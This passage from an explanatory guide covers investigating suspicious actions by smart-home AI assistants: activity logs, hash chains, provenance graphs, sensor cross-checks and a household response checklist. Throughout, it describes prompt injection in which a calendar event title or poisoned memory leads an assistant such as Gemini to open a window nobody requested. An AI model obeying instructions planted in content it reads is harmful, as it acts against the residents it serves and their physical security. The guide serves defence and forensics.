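| Lock a door | Some lock controls open Google Home | Ordinary command on many locks | Ordinary command |
| Open blinds or shutters | Ordinary command | Depends on the device | Ordinary command |

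The rules for cameras are harder to establish. *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android* (Willison, 2024) quotes an earlier version of Google's help page that listed cameras among the devices on which Gemini couldn't perform some actions, and Android Authority reports that the app opens Google Home for camera controls. But in March 2026 Google let subscribers to its top plan have Gemini search their live camera streams, and its announcement mentions no extra approval. Amazon and Apple publish much clearer guidance about locks than about cameras.

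The bottom row of the table is the weakest part of these rules. Google lists curtains, blinds and shutters among the things Gemini can control, and Apple gives "Open the living room shades at sunrise" as a sample command for Siri. The best-known attack on a home assistant raised the shutters, but the companies use their strongest confirmations for locks.

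## Activity records, alerts and what to check after a suspicious action

Planted text can make the assistant raise the shutters without anyone approving it, so a household may have to work out afterwards what happened. Its main evidence will be activity records, which list what people requested, what the assistant did and what the devices did. Neither Amazon nor Google seems to show households all of this.

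### Three records of one action

The conversation record contains what the user and the assistant said to each other. The tool-call record lists each function the model called, with its arguments and result. The device record lists changes of state, such as a window opening.

In the calendar attack on Gemini, the conversation record would show the user asking about their week, Gemini answering, and the user saying "thanks". The device record would show the window opening shortly afterwards, but nothing connecting this to the calendar. Only the tool-call record would show the calendar returning an event title that contained instructions, followed by a command to open the window that the user hadn't requested.

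A full explanation of an open window therefore needs fields from all three:

| Field | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2:14 p.m. | All three records |
| Device | Bedroom window | Tool calls and device |
| Action | Open | Tool calls |
| Who asked | Anna's phone, last words "thanks" | Conversation |
| What the assistant had just read | Calendar event from an outside sender | Tool calls |
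| Result | Window reported open eight seconds later | Device |

The "who asked" field can record only an account, a phone or a voice profile, so Anna has to say whether she made the request herself. Only the field listing what the assistant had read can expose a hijack, and it should include any saved memories as well as emails and calendar entries. Without it, a hijacked assistant leaves the same record as one that made a strange mistake.

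### What Alexa, Google Home and Home Assistant show

Alexa keeps a good record of conversations. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* explains that users can play the recordings that reached Amazon's cloud and read the transcripts, typed requests and Alexa's replies. The recordings include those made when Alexa mistook another sound for its wake word. Users can filter the history by date, device or profile, according to Amazon's *Delete Voice and Text Chat History in the Alexa App*, so a family could check what the kitchen speaker recorded on Tuesday afternoon.

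Device changes are on another page. Digital Trends says this page shows whether devices are on or off and whether Alexa can reach them. On a home automation forum, randyth (2023) reported that it also included changes Alexa hadn't triggered, such as someone using a light switch, and that Amazon would email the whole list as a spreadsheet. If that is still true, the page could show that a window opened even when the command came from another app. The user would have to match the two histories by time.

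Amazon probably has a tool-call record too. It says that after a user deletes a conversation, it may keep "records of actions Alexa took in response to your requests". But Amazon doesn't mention these records when it describes the history that users can review.

Google keeps requests to Gemini for Home in a list called Home History, which users can read in a browser. Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity* says that the company stores these requests when Voice Match and Home History are both on, and keeps them for 18 months by default. A household that never set up Voice Match may therefore have no record of conversations to check.

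The Activity tab in the Google Home app covers events such as a camera seeing an unfamiliar face. Google requires a paid subscription to show activity from other companies' devices, which could include the window. The tab can also show when someone linked a service or changed a permission, which is useful evidence of an account takeover. Droid Life's *Google Home and Gemini for Home Get Big Updates and Improvements* reports that the app now shows the history of one lock, the Nest x Yale.

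Google advertises that subscribers can also type questions to Gemini about what happened at home. This is convenient for finding a lost parcel, but it is a poor way to investigate Gemini itself. If the record includes the planted calendar title, a model asked to summarise the record will read the attacker's instructions again.

Home Assistant's logbook lists state changes and often names the automation or user responsible. Neither of the other products seems to do this as consistently. A debugging page shows each stage of recent requests to a voice assistant, and is the closest thing to a tool-call record. But Home Assistant keeps only ten days of device history unless the owner changes the setting. Apple's Home app is simpler and shows who unlocked a door and when, according to iGeeksBlog's *How to view Home app Activity History on iPhone and Mac*.

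| | Alexa | Google Home | Home Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Recordings, transcripts and replies | Requests, if Voice Match and Home History are on | Recent requests, on a debugging page |
| Tool calls | Not in Amazon's description | Not in Google's description | Partly, on the debugging page |
| Device changes | On a separate page | Activity tab, with a subscription for other brands | Logbook, often with the cause |
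| Time kept | Until deleted, or 3 or 18 months if the user chooses | 18 months for requests by default | 10 days by default |

Anyone who can log in to these histories can usually delete from them too. Google lets users remove a single request, and Amazon lets them remove selected chats. With the original Alexa, a user can even say "Delete everything I said today", so a burglar who shouted a command through the letterbox could perhaps erase it the same way. Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History* says that Alexa+ doesn't accept spoken deletion requests.

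### Making a deletion visible

A hash chain stores a record in a way that makes later changes detectable. It uses a hash function H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character produces a very different fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same fingerprint.

Each new fingerprint covers the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

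h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is entry number *i*, ‖ joins two pieces of text, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Suppose the record has four entries, with invented and shortened fingerprints:

| *i* | Entry e_i | Stored fingerprint h_i |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2:10, Anna asks about her week | 7c1e |
| 2 | 2:10, assistant reads the calendar | a903 |
| 3 | 2:14, assistant opens the bedroom window | 4fd2 |
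| 4 | 2:20, hall light on | e86b |

Suppose an intruder deletes entry 3. The hall light entry now comes straight after the calendar entry, so a program checking the record calculates H(a903 ‖ "2:20, hall light on") and gets, say, 15b7. The stored value is e86b. The mismatch shows that somebody has changed the record, but not what the missing entry was.

The hash function is public, so a careful intruder would also recalculate the last fingerprint and replace e86b with 15b7. The shortened record would then pass the check. Deleting both entries 3 and 4 is even easier, because entries 1 and 2 already have matching fingerprints.

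Keeping a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere the intruder can't change it, such as on a resident's phone, solves both problems. If someone then altered the first four entries, the record would no longer produce the fingerprint e86b. If the phone saved a new copy every hour, an intruder could rewrite at most the last hour of entries unnoticed.

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, even if it was false from the start. If the window's software reports "closed" while the window is open, the chain preserves the false report. If a former partner logs in as Anna, the chain preserves entries that attribute the partner's actions to her. And if an intruder stops the software from writing an entry, the chain can't reveal the omission because nothing was deleted.

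Users also need to delete entries for ordinary reasons. If the software chains a fingerprint of each entry instead of its text, a user can erase the text without breaking the chain. Somebody could still guess a short deleted entry, such as "window opened", and check the guess against the fingerprint. To prevent this, the software should add a secret random number to each entry before making the fingerprint, and erase the number along with the text. Neither Amazon nor Google seems to offer households a record protected in this way.

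### Tracing an action back to its cause

Even a complete list of events may not show what caused them. *Fear and Logging in the Internet of Things* (Wang, Hassan and colleagues, 2018) examined the logs of several smart-home platforms and found none good enough to diagnose an attack. One log could show that a camera detected motion at 11:13 and a light came on at 11:14, but not whether the motion had triggered the light.

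ProvThings is a system that records the links between causes and effects in a smart home. It adds a few lines of code to home automation apps and to the programs that represent devices on Samsung's SmartThings platform. Each time an app receives an event, stores a value or sends a command, the added code records which earlier item led to it. An investigator can follow the resulting graph backwards from an effect to its causes, or forwards from a cause to everything it affected.

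In the paper's example, a woman comes home to an open door and missing belongings. Weeks earlier, she had installed an app that locked the door whenever everyone left. Hidden code in the app had fetched the word "unlock" from an attacker's website and stored it. Working back from the door's unlocking, the investigator finds a timer that started when the house emptied, and also traces the stored word to the website. An ordinary log would probably have shown only that the app unlocked the door.

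The researchers tested ProvThings on 26 attacks, which they wrote as apps based on published research. Two of the researchers worked out from the code what each attack's graph should contain, and ProvThings recorded every expected node and link in all 26 cases. The simplest graph, for an unwanted unlocking, had six nodes, while the graph for an attack that flashed lights to cause seizures had 173. The researchers also designed a simpler app for ordinary users, who would need help to read a graph of that size.

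Recording causes with ProvThings added about 5% to the response time in tests with two physical devices and about 21% across 236 apps in a simulator. A busy home with 500 events a day would need only 260 KB of storage a day, so storage is not a good reason for vendors to leave causes out of their records.

ProvThings assumes that the devices and Samsung's cloud have not been compromised, so it couldn't trace an attack by someone who had replaced the window's firmware or taken over the vendor's cloud. Wang and colleagues excluded these cases because reliable tracking on a compromised device would require different hardware.

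A language model adds a difficulty that didn't exist in 2018. In an ordinary app, the code shows which value led to which command. A model reads everything in its context at once, so a graph could show that the calendar entry was there when the model opened the window, but not that the entry was the reason. If the context also contained nine emails and a saved preference, there would be eleven possible causes. An investigator could remove them one at a time and rerun the session, although the model may not behave the same way on every run. Even so, households would have far more information than they get now.

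### Checking a report against the rest of the house

All these records depend on devices reporting their state correctly. In *Peeves*, Birnbach, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) tested whether other sensors could expose a false report. A closing door shakes the wall, changes the light and briefly raises or lowers the air pressure, so other sensors should detect these changes if a report that the door closed is true. In their office, a sensor inside the fridge could detect the pressure change from the door.

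The researchers used 48 sensors to monitor 22 kinds of event over two weeks, while four people worked in the office as usual. After a day of setting up the system, they trained it on half of the remaining data and tested it on the other half. A stricter setting caught more false reports but also rejected more real events. For nine of the 22 kinds of event, the system separated real events from false reports perfectly.

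The results were much worse for some of the devices that matter most here. The table shows how many real events the system rejected when the researchers set it to catch 99.9% of false reports made at random times.

| Event | Real events in the test | Real events rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Door opened | 179 | 0 |
| Light turned on | 25 | 0 |
| Window opened | 24 | 1 |
| Window shade raised | 33 | 5 |
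| Window closed | 24 | 8 |
| Radiator turned off | 21 | 21 |

A burglar would most like to fake a "window closed" report, which was one of the hardest to check. When the system was set to catch 99% of random attempts, an attacker who could read all the sensors and wait for a good moment still got a false "window closed" past it 31% of the time. A motorised window might be even harder to check, because the people who opened the office window by hand also blocked a Wi-Fi signal, and the system used that as a clue.

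The first version of Peeves looked only for reports of events that hadn't happened, but an attacker might instead open a window and suppress the report. *Haunted house* (2022), a follow-up with the same number of sensors and event types, found that the method could detect most suppressed reports for 11 of the 22 event types without false alarms. It also showed that an attacker who could alter the sensor data might fool a single classifier, and proposed a more secure way to combine sensors.

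Sensor checks can also find faults. During the experiment, a stuck window shade acknowledged commands without moving, and a radiator valve did not detect that it was heating constantly. But even a perfect sensor check would show only that the window had opened, not who had opened it, and putting microphones, thermal cameras and motion sensors in every room would take away a good deal of the residents' privacy.

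A language model could instead look for odd combinations in the device record, without extra sensors. The SmartBench tests by Zou and colleagues suggest that models from 2025 would have raised too many false alarms. GPT-5 did fairly well when given the state of every device at one moment, finding 68.9% of the abnormal cases and wrongly flagging 5.5% of the normal ones. It had also generated some of the normal cases, which may have helped it. At that false-alarm rate, checking a real home every hour would still produce about one false alarm a day.

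The models had more trouble with sequences of events, which are better evidence of an attack. GPT-5 found 48.8% of the abnormal sequences and wrongly flagged 22.2% of the normal ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 91.0% of the abnormal sequences but also flagged 78.2% of the normal ones.

Zou and colleagues also scored how well a model picked out the devices responsible. If A is the set of devices at fault and P is the set the model named, the score is

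|A ∩ P| / |A ∪ P|

which is the number of devices in both sets divided by the number in either. Suppose the heater and air conditioner are at fault, and the model names both but adds a lamp and a blind. Its score is 2/4, or 0.5. The best average in the study was 0.491 for single moments and 0.365 for sequences. Newer models should score higher.

### Alerts, undo buttons and manual controls

An alert can prompt someone to read the activity record, which is only useful if it's read. Alerts work best for rare events that would be serious if no resident wanted them, such as a window opening while every resident's phone is elsewhere. Each alert should include the action, the time, what triggered it and whether anyone was home, as in "Bedroom window opened at 2:14 p.m. by the assistant, nobody home". Alerts for windows and locks are safer coming from the device maker's own app, because an intruder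 in the assistant account may be able to turn off that account's notifications.

An undo button can then reverse some actions remotely. It should restore the previous setting, so a thermostat that had been set to 19 degrees returns to 19 rather than turning off. It should also send the command through ordinary software, without relying on the model to interpret "undo".

Nassi and colleagues used ease of reversal to grade how much an attack disrupts a user's daily life. Turning a light off counts as minor because the user can turn it back on, while the loss of a whole account is critical. Even a successful undo can leave some harm behind:

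| Action | What undo can do | What it can't reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Open a window | Close it | A theft, or photos taken through it |
| Switch on a boiler | Switch it off | The energy it used |
| Unlock a door | Lock it again | A person already inside |
| Stream a camera | Stop the stream | Copies that viewers made |
| Add a member to the home | Remove the member | Anything they read, or other access they set up |

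Undoing an action can also cause harm. Closing a motorised window remotely could trap a child's fingers, and locking a door could leave someone outside. The person undoing the action should be able to see the room or ask somebody who can.

Residents at home are better off with a manual control that doesn't depend on the assistant, such as a wall switch for the blinds, a key for the lock or the boiler's own control panel. It helps to try these in advance, since some smart valves and motors are awkward to move by hand. Closing a window by hand doesn't stop the assistant from opening it again, so the motor also needs a switch or plug that cuts its power.

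Pressing the microphone button on an Echo speaker disconnects power to the microphones and turns on a red light, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*.

### Who else reads the record

The activity records that help explain why a window opened can also reveal residents' routines, such as who is usually home on Tuesdays. Google's Activity tab can include familiar faces and people talking, and Alexa's history can contain voice recordings of residents and their guests. An intruder who gets into either account can use these records to learn when the house is likely to be empty.

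The person who set up the system may be a more common reader of the activity history. An abusive partner with the main account could hear a woman ask for a helpline number or see that she left the house at night. Research by Freed and colleagues on stalking suggests that abusers need no technical skill to do this, since the history is an ordinary screen in the app.

Keeping fewer records protects the user but makes a suspicious action harder to investigate. If an Alexa user chooses not to save recordings, Amazon keeps the text for 30 days after the chat was last active, according to Amazon's *Delete Alexa Voice Recordings and Transcripts Automatically*. Without recordings, the user can't check whose voice gave a command, and Alexa's voice recognition stops working. Thirty days may also be too short to find the source of a false preference that the assistant saved months earlier. Three months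 seems a reasonable compromise for most homes, and both companies offer it.

Hash chains make the conflict worse because they reveal deletions. An intruder can't quietly remove the entry about the window, but if a frightened resident deletes her question about a helpline, her partner can see that she deleted something at 9:40 on Sunday evening, even though the words are gone.

Every adult in the home has a good reason to see when the front door opened, but few need to read each other's questions. It would help if vendors let each resident see only their own conversations, while sharing the history of locks and windows with the whole household. That shared history would still expose people's movements, so someone living with an abuser should not assume that a private conversation history makes the assistant safe to confide in.

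### What to do after a suspicious action

Suppose someone comes home and finds the bedroom window open. If a burglar might still be inside, they should leave and call the police. If a current or former partner might be responsible, it is safer to contact a support organisation, on a phone the partner has never had access to, before changing anything. Otherwise, following the steps below in order makes the home safe without destroying the evidence.

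1. Make the home safe by hand. Close the window, cut the power to its motor and check the other windows, the doors and the boiler. Turn off the speaker's microphone. Don't ask the assistant to do any of this.
2. Write down the time and what was open or running, and take photos. Don't reset anything yet, because a reset may erase the device's history.
3. Read the records through an independent channel. Start with the window maker's own app, if it uses a separate account, and find the exact time the window opened. Then read the assistant's device history and conversation history in a browser, and take screenshots. Don't ask the assistant to summarise them.
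4. Ask everyone in the household whether they opened the window, gave a command or wrote an automation that could have done it. This step will explain most cases.
5. Look through the calendar, emails and messages that the assistant could have read before the window opened. Then check its saved memories, the members of the home, the linked services and the list of active sessions.
6. Use the table to find the explanation that best fits.

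| What the household finds | What it points to |
|---|---|
| A request from a resident that the assistant misheard | An ordinary error |
| An automation that a resident remembers writing | An ordinary automation |
| A recording of a stranger, or of a resident who was out | Impersonation of the user |
| A chat about the calendar or email, and a message that contains orders to the assistant | Hijack |
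| A saved preference that nobody gave | Hijack through the assistant's memory |
| No matching conversation, but an unfamiliar session, member or linked service | Takeover of the assistant account |
| A command in the window maker's app but not in the assistant's history | Takeover of the maker's account or cloud, or a resident using that app |
| An app that shows the window as closed while it is open | A faulty sensor, or takeover of the window's software |
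| A spoken answer that is missing from the real assistant's history | Impersonation of the assistant, or a deleted entry |
| Nothing in any record | Someone opened it by hand, or the record is incomplete |

Some findings fit more than one row. A former partner who has a resident's password may appear in the record as that resident, so the household should trust the resident's denial over the name in the record. An automation can also be part of an attack if someone else wrote or changed it.

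7. Apply the remedy for that cause.

After an account takeover, the owner should secure the email account first, because an intruder who can read it can reset the other passwords. This means using a device the intruder hasn't touched to change the password, check the recovery address and phone number, and end all other sessions. The owner should then do the same for the assistant account and the window maker's account, and remove any members, linked services and access tokens that nobody recognises. If these accounts look normal but the maker's app still shows a command that nobody gave, the owner should ask the maker where it came from and leave the motor unplugged until the maker explains it.

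After a hijack, the first step is to save a screenshot of the planted message and delete the original through the ordinary calendar or email app. If the assistant's memory is cleared first, the assistant could read the message again and save the same false preference. The next steps are to remove the false memories and start a new conversation. With Alexa, deleting the old conversation isn't enough, because Amazon may still keep preferences and notes. Amazon also warns that data may continue to influence Alexa's answers while a deletion is in progress, so it makes sense to leave the window disconnected for a few days.

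If someone impersonated the user, a new password won't help. It's better to move the speaker away from the door or window, remove unfamiliar Bluetooth devices, and stop the assistant from opening the window by voice, or at least require a PIN or an unlocked phone. If an app or skill was imitating the assistant, it's best to remove it and change any password or PIN that anyone gave it.

If an attacker has taken over the window itself, it should stay off the network until the owner has reset it to its factory settings and installed the maker's latest software. If the app still shows the wrong position after that, the sensor may be broken, but the motor should stay unplugged until someone has repaired or replaced it.

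8. Reconnect one thing at a time, with somebody standing by the window. If it opens again without a request, unplug it and go back to the records, starting with the new time.
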